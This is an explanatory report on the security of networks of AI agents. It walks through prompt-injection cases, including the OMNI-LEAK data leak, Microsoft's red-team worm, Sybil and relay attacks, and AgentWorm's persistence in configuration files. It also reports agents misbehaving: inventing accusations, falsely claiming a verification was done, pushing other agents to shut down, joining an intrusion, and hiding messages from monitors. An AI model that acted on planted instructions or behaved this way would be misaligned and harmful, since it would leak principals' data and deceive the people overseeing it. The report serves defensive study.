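# Securing networks of autonomous AI agents: trust, observability and proactive risk management

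## What a network of AI agents is and what securing it requires

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A company's purchasing agent, for instance, might search suppliers' catalogues, ask a supplier's agent for a quote and place an order with the company's money. Agents form an agent network when they affect one another, either by exchanging messages or by using the same forum, file store or market. Securing such a network means keeping the agents from leaking data, spending money or damaging systems against their principals' wishes, even when someone is trying to make them do so.

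*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) breaks a single agent down into a model, a memory, design patterns for reasoning, tools and guardrails (the checks on what the agent takes in and does). A language model alone keeps no record between calls and produces only text, so ordinary code runs it in a loop. The code gives the model the goal and the history so far, the model writes the next action, and the code carries it out, such as a database query or an email. The code then adds the result to the history and calls the model again. All the information the agent uses therefore reaches it as input to the model, and it can affect the outside world only through its tools.

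By late 2026, this loop can run for a long time without help. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts that length at up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. In March 2025 it was about an hour. An agent that does a day's work unattended takes many actions between human checks.

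The two main kinds of network differ in who owns the agents. In a team run by one owner, a central agent (the orchestrator) typically splits up a request, hands the pieces to specialist agents and combines their answers. The owner picks the models, issues the credentials, keeps the logs and can shut the network down. In an open network, agents from different developers interact on behalf of different principals. The agents' goals may conflict, agents join and leave, and nobody holds all the logs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system broadly enough to cover both kinds, including agents that never exchange a message but change an environment they share.

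Such networks already exist, and Microsoft has run attack tests on a live one with more than 100 agents. Agents can connect to tools and data through one open standard, MCP, and exchange tasks with each other through another, A2A. The distinction between the two kinds of network is also less clear in practice. A closed team that reads customers' emails, for example, takes in text from people its owner has never met.

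### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in an agent's input so that the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, which requires no access to the recruiter's system.

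Older technology had the same problem of mixing data with commands, and engineers mostly fixed it. Telephone lines once carried control signals and voices together, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a new signalling system moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s, so whistling no longer worked. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the user's text separate from the command, so the database engine never executes that text.

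Language models have no separate channel for instructions. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next, and nothing in that process marks which tokens are instructions. Developers can train a model to prioritize its owner's instructions, label outside text as data, or run detectors. David C expects these measures to make successful attacks less likely but never rule them out, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. David C advises developers to assume that the model will sometimes be tricked and to use ordinary code to limit what it can then do. David C also passes on a simple rule that a model reading text from some party should, during that time, have no more privileges than that party.

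The problem gets worse when agents communicate with each other. Ordinary services exchange messages in fixed formats. A payment service, for example, expects an amount, a currency and an account number, and a persuasive sentence in the amount field just produces an error. An agent, however, may read any message as an instruction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) describes natural language in agents as at once the input data, the control logic and the communication protocol. A deceived agent's output then becomes the input of the next agent, which is designed to act on other agents' messages. Requiring fixed formats for all agents would remove much of the danger, but also much of the benefit of using agents, which is that they can handle requests nobody wrote a format for.

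### Why safe agents can form an unsafe network

Suppose an office runs one agent that can read private files but not send mail, and another that can send mail but not read the files. Neither can leak the files alone, so an auditor who examines them separately finds no problem. But if the first agent passes a summary of the files to the second, together they can leak private information without either exceeding its permissions.

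Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in networks of AI agents non-compositional: "Individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems." They attribute this to how the agents interact, for example through private information that different agents hold, state that they share, and network effects that amplify a small disturbance.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a version of the claim. Applied to the office, write *u*₁ for "can read the files", *u*₂ for "can send mail" and *f* for the forbidden result, "the files reach an outsider". One rule links them: *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*, and neither does so alone. The closure cl(*A*) of a set of capabilities *A* is everything that anyone can reach from *A* by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then:

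cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}

cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}

cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

Two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe, so certifying agents one at a time doesn't guarantee that the group is safe. Spera concedes that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied for decades how privileges combine. Computing the closure of the combined set is fast, so anyone who knows the rules can use the same mathematics to check the whole network. People can write down the rules for tools with documented effects, and Spera found "both are needed" dependencies in 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks. For agents that improvise in natural language, a complete list of rules seems out of reach. The model also pools capabilities as soon as two agents join, whereas real agents need a channel between them, which a defender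 can police.

An attacker can exploit this. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) examines agent skills, the add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. It starts from a harmful behaviour, works out which capabilities that behaviour needs, and looks for pairs of harmless skills that together provide them. It found suitable skills in public repositories and did not need to modify any of them. By the definition in *AGATE* (2026), the harm in such cases lies in the order, arguments and authorisation of operations that can each be legitimate.

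Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, built and attacked a system very close to the office example. It had an orchestrator, an agent that queried a staff database and an agent that sent email. Access control worked, so when an unprivileged user asked a question, the database agent could not tell that the private table existed. The attacker instead planted instructions in a text field of the public table. When a privileged employee asked a harmless question that touched this field, the database agent read the planted text and fetched employees' social security numbers under the employee's authority. It passed the numbers to the orchestrator with a request to email them out, and the email agent sent them.

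Naik and colleagues ran this 3,000 times on each of five models, and four leaked. GPT-4.1 mini leaked about once in every four to nine queries, o4-mini almost never, and Claude Sonnet 4 not at all. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may resist better, so the rates matter less than the result of mixing models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the roles below it, the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 queries, which testing Claude Sonnet 4 alone would not have revealed. The weaker agent had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the text that reached the stronger agent contained no direct sign of an attack.

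Another variant removed the email agent and had the attack copy the private data into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt when it worked alone as the database agent, but when it worked behind an orchestrator running the same model, the attack succeeded about once in 78 queries on the smallest database. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, became somewhat harder to attack with an orchestrator in front of it. Some models leaked data even when a single agent could both read private data and write to a public place, so the attack does not always need two agents. The danger comes from combining the two permissions, and splitting them between agents helps only if something controls what passes from one to the other.

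Telling whether a failure belongs to the network therefore requires a control experiment. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, proposes removing the link between the agents and running the attack again. If the failure stays the same, it came from a single agent. If it shrinks, interaction amplified it, and if it vanishes, the combination of agents produced it. Collusion and rigged votes need a different comparison because they exist only between agents. Yang and colleagues add that interaction does not always make a system less secure, which fits the Gemini result.

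On an open network, there may be nobody who can check a combination of agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recount an experiment in which Jones and colleagues played an attacker and split a task between two models from different developers. Claude 3 Opus was capable but refused harmful requests, while the other, a Llama 2 model, was weaker and had no working safeguards. Together the models produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for either one alone.

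### Three questions for any agent network

Trustworthiness is the degree to which others can check a party's identity, authority and behaviour instead of assuming them. In many networks, others cannot establish who an agent is or what it may do. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most current deployments let agents reuse the credentials of a human user or a service account, so the record of an agent's action may carry an employee's name. Delegation, which means passing some of one's authority to another agent so that it can do part of a task, makes these checks harder. Yang and colleagues find a recurring failure across the literature in which the origin, purpose or scope of the authority is lost somewhere along the chain, even though each handoff still looks valid.

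Observability is the ability to work out from recorded data what a system did and why. In the office example, the reader agent's log shows a permitted read and the mailer agent's log shows a permitted email, so the leak is visible only in a record that connects the two. Even a complete record may not expose every message, because agents can hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point to schemes for doing this that no statistical test can detect. A record of where harm travelled also does not establish which interaction caused it.

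Proactive risk management means finding, limiting and preparing for failures before they occur. Naik and colleagues estimate that in a company of 100 people, an attack that works once in 500 queries could leak data within five days. Cancelling a stolen password stops further misuse but can't undo a leak, so measures to limit the damage from an undetected attack have to be in place before it starts.

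Engineers of distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network, have worked on versions of these questions for decades. Six of their practices are candidates for agent networks:

- Zero trust means checking every request on its merits, wherever in the network it comes from.
- Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions that its task needs.
- Fault tolerance means designing a system to keep working correctly when some of its components fail, or even when they lie to the others.
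- Tracing means linking the records of all the steps that one request causes across several components.
- Isolation means running a component in a closed-off environment, so that a failure inside it cannot spread.
- A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measurement passes a set limit.

The office example suggests that the transfer will not be automatic. Each agent in it satisfied least privilege on its own, and a zero-trust check on the email would have found a genuine agent making a request within its permissions. Such checks can still protect the whole network, but only under certain conditions, which *CONTINUITY* (2026) tries to specify. Facts such as who asked and where the data came from must reach the next check unchanged, or any change must come with a justification that the check can verify. Authority must not grow along the way, and no action may bypass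 the checks.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues likewise doubt that zero trust and conventional threat monitoring will be enough as they stand, and they set out a research agenda. It includes designing environments that cap the worst possible harm even when nobody detects the attack, and giving free-form conversation some of the guarantees that cryptography gives to fixed protocols. Another part concerns evidence. A digital signature can establish where data came from but not whether it was true, and agents make the data's origin harder to trace each time they summarise and merge what they receive. Monitoring has to cover agents' memories as well as their messages, because an attacker can plant an instruction that lies dormant. Methods for assigning blame mostly assume that all participants are honest. The agenda also covers containment, which includes dividing a network into sections and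 halting agents once someone has detected an attack.

Securing a network of agents tends to make it less useful. For example, software can disrupt hidden messages by paraphrasing everything that agents send one another. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a test of this on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Without paraphrasing, the team fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts at programming small games. That number fell to 4 with paraphrasing, and to 3 when the paraphrasing took context into account. Some hidden channels survived the paraphrasing.

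The trade-off is not always that bad, and according to the agenda, a network could turn out more robust than a single agent. Peigné and colleagues simulated a chemical laboratory run by seven agents, one of which spread malicious instructions that could lead to an explosion. With no defence, 76.7% of runs ended safely. Giving each agent a false memory of having once refused such an instruction raised the share to 83.3%. When the memory also included warning the other agents, the share reached 90.0%, and the agents still accepted unusual but harmless requests about as often as before.

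## Microsoft's attack tests on a live network of more than 100 agents

In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft Research described in *Red-teaming a network of agents* how they had attacked a network of more than 100 AI agents running inside the company. Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Each agent acted for a particular person and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer woke each agent every few minutes so it could read, post and reply without anyone prompting it, and it kept its context between wakings.

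The agents could post, comment and vote in a shared forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, pay each other from a wallet and trade in a marketplace. The platform had some basic protections. It made agents wait 30 minutes between posts and limited their use of tools. Votes from other agents added up to a reputation score, and agents with low scores lost access to certain tools. By the time of the tests, the agents had been talking for weeks and had built up relationships and reputations. Two of the four attacks made use of this history, which agents started fresh for a benchmark don't have.

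### Four attacks

The first attack was a worm, a message that gets each recipient to pass it on. The researchers sent one agent a message, presented as a game, with a request for private data from the principal's wallet and an instruction to forward the request to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group complied. After six hops the message came back to the first agent, and it went on circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had caused more than 100 model calls, billed to the victims' principals. The worm also worked as a denial-of-service attack, because it used up tool budgets that the agents needed for their own tasks.

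*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft article published six days later, describes the message as passing through more than 100 agents. The original report, which is the better source, gives six agents and more than 100 model calls.

Microsoft Research writes that testing agents in isolation could not reproduce any of the attacks, but this is only partly true for the worm. In the control experiment that Yang and colleagues propose, the first agent would presumably still hand over the wallet data, since a message from a stranger was enough to make it do so. The network allowed the attacker to get data from six agents by contacting only one.

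In the second attack, the researchers manipulated an agent into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few others to upvote and comment on the post. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, with 108 from the agent that posted the claim. Some agents invented incidents to support it. Another agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes, which on this platform moves an agent closer to losing tools. The wait between posts evidently did not stop agents from commenting. The attacker never posted, and nothing in the activity pointed back to the attacker.

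The third attack was a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several independent ones. Using only the standard sign-up, the researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each wrote separately to a victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it, so a cautious agent that checked the story was checking it with the attacker. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with a list of five agents it had corresponded with, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. A third reported that it had already completed the verification, although the system logs contained no sign of this.

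Microsoft Research reports that "many" agents complied and some refused. One that refused wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". Agreement is evidence only if the parties are independent, which is also why fake identities defeat voting among agents.

The fourth attack used an agent as a relay. The target agent held information about its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The attacker wrote only to an intermediary agent, giving it an invented helper role and asking it to report back on the target. The intermediary wrote its own friendlier, more detailed request rather than forwarding the attacker's message, and over five messages the target disclosed all four items. After one hop, the target could see no trace of the attacker, so reconstructing the relay requires records of both conversations.

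The rewriting hid the attack, as the paraphrase in *OMNI-LEAK* did, and made the request more persuasive. Other agents on Microsoft's platform sent the attacker summaries of private messages, and some sent fabricated security alerts to their own principals, so the attack reached people the attacker had never contacted.

### Agents that warned one another

A few agents became more careful without anyone telling them to. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its principal's data. After the attacks set off a discussion in the forum, another agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the top posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some new agents picked up the norm before they had faced any attacks.

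This is encouraging, but Microsoft Research gives no success rates from before and after the manifesto, so the size of the effect is unknown. The warnings also spread through the same forum and voting as the false accusation. If agents adopt norms because they are popular, they will presumably adopt harmful ones too.

Both had appeared in a smaller live test two months earlier. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers test a handful of agents for two weeks. The six named agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had email accounts, lasting memory, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own machines. When a researcher asked two of them separately to move a file, one refused and the other complied. In a shared channel, the agent that had refused then warned that the requests followed a pattern typical of social engineering (tricking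 someone into granting access), and the other said it would stop complying.

In another trial, someone emailed these same two agents, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly refused to believe it. But they checked the claim by asking the chat account, which the email had told them not to trust, and then congratulated each other on the result. If the email had been true, the same check would have given the same answer. The fake auditors on Microsoft's platform exploited this weakness by controlling the place where the victim went for confirmation.

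Shapira and colleagues also found slower ways for control to spread. A researcher persuaded one agent to adopt a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to it in memory. The document was on an outside website, where the researcher could still edit it. After the researcher changed it, the agent removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being prompted. A filter that inspected the link when it was first shared would have found a harmless document.

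Other trials more closely resembled the Microsoft attacks. Two agents asked to keep replying to each other did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens and designing a protocol for working together. A researcher impersonating the owner got an agent to email a defamatory warning about a person to its full mailing list and beyond. But an agent asked to broadcast a disguised malicious message to other agents decoded it, recognised its purpose and refused. Similar attempts using images and fake system commands also failed.

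Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate how often they occur. People started most of the agents' actions, partly because the timers meant to wake the agents often malfunctioned. The Microsoft network was much closer to running by itself.

### What Microsoft proposed

Microsoft Research recommends that platform operators watch for unusual traffic patterns and record which agent told what to whom. Operators should also limit how many hops a message can travel and how often agents can send, quarantine suspected outbreaks, and add friction to slow viral spread. The report suggests countering manufactured agreement by making fake identities harder to create and checking that sources are independent. Agents should require a stated reason before they act and should not believe a claim just because several peers repeat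 it. The report also recommends that developers train models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input, and that people have a reliable way to step in.

Requiring a stated reason would have stopped little here, because the attackers supplied one, whether a game, an audit or a helper role. Training and instructions are probably helpful but insufficient. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a later controlled benchmark, explicitly telling agents to act in the user's best interest improved their performance, but it remained well below what a trustworthy delegate should achieve. The platform measures have the advantage of not depending on any agent's judgement.

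The tests do not show which of the measures work, because the researchers did not compare the platform with and without them. They attacked one platform, with six agents in the worm's test group and three fake accounts in the Sybil attack. They did not report how often they repeated each attack, or whether the GPT-5-class agents resisted better than those on GPT-4o. All of these models are now old. The platform also had a single owner with access to all the logs, unlike an open network. The tests are good evidence that each attack can succeed among agents with real histories, but they provide almost no information about how often.

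### The arithmetic of spread

Whether a malicious message dies out or takes over a network depends mainly on two numbers. Suppose that each deceived agent contacts *k* others, and that a share *p* of those comply and pass the message on. Each victim then produces on average

*R* = *kp*

new victims. Epidemiologists call *R* the reproduction number. Starting from one deceived agent, the expected sizes of the successive generations are 1, *R*, *R*², *R*³ and so on. If *R* is below 1, these add up to a finite total:

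1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

If *k* = 3 and half of the contacted agents comply, *R* = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the outbreak grows. The tenth generation would have about 58 victims, bringing the total to about 171. If 30% comply, *R* = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the expected total is 1 / (1 − 0.9), or ten agents, including the first. The outbreak grows when *p* is above 1/*k*, here one third. Making agents harder to deceive helps much more near that threshold than far above it. Cutting *p* from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, leaves *R* at 1.8, so the outbreak still grows.

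These are averages, and chance matters while an outbreak is small. Let *q* be the probability that a chain started by one victim eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of the *k* contacts must either refuse or start a chain that itself dies out, so

*q* = (1 − *p* + *pq*)^*k*

For *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.5, the solution is *q* = √5 − 2, or about 0.24. Roughly one attempt in four dies out even though the worm is well above the threshold, so a defender learns little from a single test in which the message dies out. An attacker who starts three separate chains has a 99% chance that at least one survives.

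*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) applies the same mathematics to agents that launch other agents. If each agent makes *b* attempts to launch another and the controlling software approves each attempt with a fixed probability, the population is certain to die out only if that probability is at most 1/*b*. Above that threshold, denying some requests is not enough to contain the population, but a finite cap on total activations is.

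Such a budget ended the worm on Microsoft's platform. Each agent there forwarded the message to one other agent, and all of them complied, so *k* = 1, *p* = 1 and *R* = 1. At that value, the number of active copies neither grows nor shrinks. The message kept circulating because agents that had already complied did so again, which the simple model leaves out, so the resources it used were not limited by the number of agents. If the message had asked for three recipients, the number of active copies could have tripled with every step. The figure of six agents is therefore a poor guide to how far such a message could travel.

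The controls that Microsoft Research proposes act on different parts of the formula. The table starts from *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.5.

| Control | What it changes | *R* | Expected total of deceived agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.5 | Grows until the network runs out of agents |
| Agents that resist better | *p* falls to 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Rate limit that allows one contact in all | *k* falls to 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
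| Quarantine after half the contacts, on average | *k* falls to 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Hop limit of four | The chain stops after four generations | 1.5 | About 13 |

A hop limit caps how many times a message can be passed on, without changing *R*. It works well against a slow worm but badly against a fast one, which at *R* = 4.2 can reach about 400 agents in four hops. The platform also has to recognise when one message led to another. In the relay attack, the intermediary wrote a new message, so a hop counter attached to the text would have reset to zero.

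If a deceived agent stays deceived, a limit on messages per hour delays its contacts without preventing them, so the limit slows the spread but does not change *R*. For classic internet worms, *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) derives that the time until a given share of vulnerable machines is infected is inversely proportional to the rate at which infected machines contact others. Halving the rate doubles the time that administrators have to respond.

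Quarantine turns this time into a lower *R*. If a deceived agent contacts *c* others per hour and the operator isolates it after *T* hours, then *k* = *cT* and

*R* = *cTp*

With three contacts an hour, isolation after one hour and *p* = 0.5, *R* is 1.5. Halving either the contact rate or the delay reduces it to 0.75, and halving both reduces it to about 0.38. The worm on the live platform ran its whole course in a little over twelve minutes, faster than most human responses, so isolation would have to be automatic to happen in time.

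Spread is hard to prevent on a public forum because one post can reach every agent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies this to StockAgent, a simulated stock market with a forum where every agent reads every post, so *k* is the number of agents minus one. Even the most resistant model it considers passes the threshold with more than ten agents. To stay below the threshold with 100 agents, *p* would have to be under about 1%. Agents on a real platform read only some of the posts, so the true *k* is lower, but the false accusation in Microsoft's test still drew in 42 agents.

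Averages can also hide an outbreak in a network with different kinds of agents. A worked example in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) has two groups, well-connected agents and more isolated ones that still read some of what the first group writes. Its numbers are illustrative. Each deceived connected agent deceives on average 0.75 others of its own kind and 0.40 isolated ones. Each deceived isolated agent deceives 0.45 of its own kind and 0.55 connected ones. Within either group, then, the message would die out. The growth of the whole outbreak per generation is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these four numbers:

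*R* = (1.20 + √0.97) / 2 ≈ 1.09

This is above 1, because each group keeps reinfecting the other. An auditor who tested the two groups separately would pass both.

### How often agents comply, and what stops them

Several experiments have tried to measure spread under controlled conditions. In an early one, *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated small towns of agents running on GPT-4o. The agents talked in random pairs, and one of them started with a self-copying instruction. The infection reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of ten and 6.3 turns in a town of twenty. If each carrier meets one other agent per turn, the number of carriers can at most double each turn, so the infection needs at least four turns to reach ten agents and five to reach twenty. The measured averages are close to these minimums, so almost every meeting must have passed the infection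 on.

The spread depended on the agents' memories. They recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, recency and relevance, and the infection lasted only when the message also tricked the model into rating it as highly important. Otherwise it died out after about three turns. Lee and Tiwari also tested defences on a chain of agents. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it lowered the attack's success by only 5%. When they marked text from other agents with a special symbol and adapted the attack to this defence, 76% of attacks still succeeded. Using both defences together stopped every attack they tried, though they warn that automatically generated attacks might do better than their handwritten ones.

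Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved from simulated towns to software that people use. In *AgentWorm*, first circulated as *ClawWorm*, they attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal-agent program with more than 40,000 active copies. They ran it unmodified on an isolated test network. Their worm gets an agent to save malicious instructions in a configuration file that the agent reads at every start. The agent then carries out those instructions each time it restarts and passes them to the agents it talks to.

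In 2,250 trials across five models, the worm completed the full cycle of saving, executing and spreading in 63% of cases. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Among delivery methods, add-on skills from the public marketplace had the highest rate, at 82%. The worm succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2 in 54% of first attempts, and in 78% of cases when it could try up to three times. The researchers restarted 90 infected agents five times each, and none removed the instructions by itself. When agents had to retell the instructions in their own words, the message became vaguer and less authoritative with each hop. These chains averaged 3.0 hops out of a possible five, compared with 4.8 for the skills.

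Zhang and colleagues then assume that each agent meets five others per cycle of interaction, which gives *R* = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for the weakest model and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for the strongest. The five is a guess, unlike the measured compliance rates, and *R* depends equally on both. These values also count only the agents infected in one cycle, although an infected agent keeps spreading the worm until someone cleans it. Zhang and colleagues project that the infection settles at 95% to 97% of the network if operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and at 37% to 58% if they clean half.

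The paper concludes that frequent clean-up alone cannot prevent an ecosystem-wide compromise. By its own formula, however, the outbreak dies out if clean-up reaches more than about 67% of infected agents per cycle for the strongest model, or 81% for the weakest. Those rates are high, and if a cycle lasts minutes, only an automatic system could reach them. Under the formula's assumptions, cleaned agents can also be reinfected immediately, whereas a quarantined agent is out of the network. According to the paper, the worm would probably spread more slowly outside the laboratory, because real channels are full of other messages and have people watching.

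The share *p* also depends on the attack, so no single number describes a model. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 trade coffee beans with itself 1,000 times, and neither side ever accepted a loss. They then gave the buyer strategies that a model had generated from thousands of Wikipedia articles. Many of these strategies would seem absurd to a human reader, but the seller sometimes sold below cost. Tests with handwritten attacks probably understate what an automated attacker could achieve.

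An agent's record on its own tasks also does not predict how it will react to other agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four model set-ups in 20 scenarios. On normal tasks, the agents took harmful actions 0% to 5% of the time. When they inherited a task that another agent had begun unsafely, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone directly requested the same harm.

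Wu and colleagues were responding to an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board during an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside investigation counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Agents have therefore already coordinated on a far larger scale than in Microsoft's test. It is less clear how the coordination spread, because the agents might have found the board independently. Wu and colleagues do not claim to have demonstrated a self-sustaining outbreak.

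*AgentWorm* also compares defences under the same attack, which the Microsoft tests do not. With no defence, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials on the four models used for this part. Adding general advice to be careful to the agent's instructions lowered this to 55%. The most specific rules that Zhang and colleagues could find in public templates, which forbid changing the configuration files at the request of outsiders, lowered it to 37%. Restricting the commands that an agent may run stopped the harmful payload completely, but the worm still saved itself in 75% of cases and spread in 70%, so infected agents look healthy while they infect others. Isolating the agent's tools in a sandbox whose files are deleted at the end of the session brought all of these figures to zero.

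OpenClaw already includes this sandbox. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable configuration files that users had published, and none had it switched on, although 62% required a login to reach the agent. A login does not stop a worm that arrives through a conversation the agent is already having. Switching the sandbox on by default would clearly help, but it would not have stopped the worm on Microsoft's platform, because that worm did not need to save a file. It spread through the agent directory, the wallet and the messaging tool, all of which an agent needs to do its job.

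## Moltbook: an open agent network without reliable identity

Unlike Microsoft's internal network, Moltbook let anyone add an agent, or something that appeared to be one. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the site on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch.

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, the open-source program that the *AgentWorm* experiments attacked. Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. It runs on the owner's computer, takes requests through messaging apps, and can use the email, files and other accounts that the owner connects to it. People extend it with skills. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) explains that a skill is a package of written instructions with optional scripts, and that those scripts can steal a user's cryptocurrency.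 The public registry, ClawHub, held at least 5,705 skills, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). 404 Media reports that the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly used the registry to demonstrate a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they choose to install.

Agents join Moltbook through a skill too. The owner sends the agent a link to an instruction file. The agent follows the instructions to register an account and sends back a claim link. The owner then posts on X to confirm ownership.

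### From launch to breach in four days

On 30 January, Moltbook's front page listed 32,912 agents. A day later, the security company Wiz found about 1.5 million in the site's database.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how its researchers gained access to the site's database within minutes by browsing the site. Moltbook's pages contained a key that let a visitor's browser query the database. This common design is safe if the database also has rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so the key gave any visitor access to everything in it, including 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. O'Reilly independently found the same flaw, and 404 Media reported that it let anyone take control of the agents' accounts. Schlicht had said publicly that an AI wrote all of the site's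 code.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first fix, at 23:29, closed access to the table of agents, but an hour later Wiz found that it could still edit any post on the site, and changed one to prove it. The last fix came at 01:00 on 1 February. Moltbook then went offline and cancelled every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) puts the outage at 44 hours, which fits the site going offline on 1 February and restarting on 3 February.

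Meta bought the site on 10 March for an undisclosed price. By then, the number of registered agents had almost stopped growing. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) gives 2,852,409 agents on 3 March, and the site listed 2,895,874 on 6 June, an increase of 1.5%. The site described 206,839 of these, about 7%, as human-verified.

### Why one leak exposed every agent

Moltbook accepted any request that included an agent's authentication token, a secret string, as coming from that agent. It stored all the tokens in readable form in one table, so anyone who could query the table could post and send messages as any agent, including those with the highest reputations. Each record also held the code for claiming ownership of the agent, so the leak weakened the evidence of who owned it.

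Some of the private messages contained keys to OpenAI's services, and cancelling Moltbook's own tokens did not protect those keys. Issuing new tokens also could not show which earlier posts and votes were genuine.

A stolen token let an attacker speak on Moltbook as the agent it belonged to, but did not give the attacker control of the program on the owner's computer. To make other agents do something, the attacker still needed them to read a post and act on it.

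### How a timer turns a forum into a delivery channel

OpenClaw's scheduler, the heartbeat, regularly wakes the agent to work through a checklist. In launch week, Moltbook's skill told agents to add an item to this checklist that had them fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server every four hours or more and follow it. Willison immediately warned of the risk if the site's owner turned malicious or someone broke into the site. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interval later fell to 30 minutes.

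Agents follow this file by design, so whoever edits it can change their behaviour without deceiving them. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the site's instructions over 40 days. New rate limits and content filters changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. Posts per day halved after the file was redesigned in March. ClawHub's automated scan flags the skill because an operator could use the hosted files to change what agents do, and it advises users to review those files before installing the skill. But a review at installation can't catch later changes. The editable "constitution" in *Agents of Chaos* had the same problem.

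Wiz showed that outsiders could edit posts, but not that they could edit this file. Posts can still carry prompt injections. While a person has to open a post, believe it and act on it, a Moltbook agent fetches new posts automatically on a timer, and the same program may be able to run commands and use its owner's accounts. If agents wake at random points in a four-hour cycle, a new post can reach half of them within two hours and all of them within four, provided it stays in the part of the feed they read. With a 30-minute cycle, these times fall to 15 and 30 minutes. Moltbook took 2 hours and 38 minutes after Wiz's report to block the editing of posts. On a four-hour cycle, about two thirds of active agents would have visited in that time.

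Checking each post separately may not be enough. Fortune (2026) quoted a warning that an agent can store harmless-looking fragments in its memory and later assemble them into instructions.

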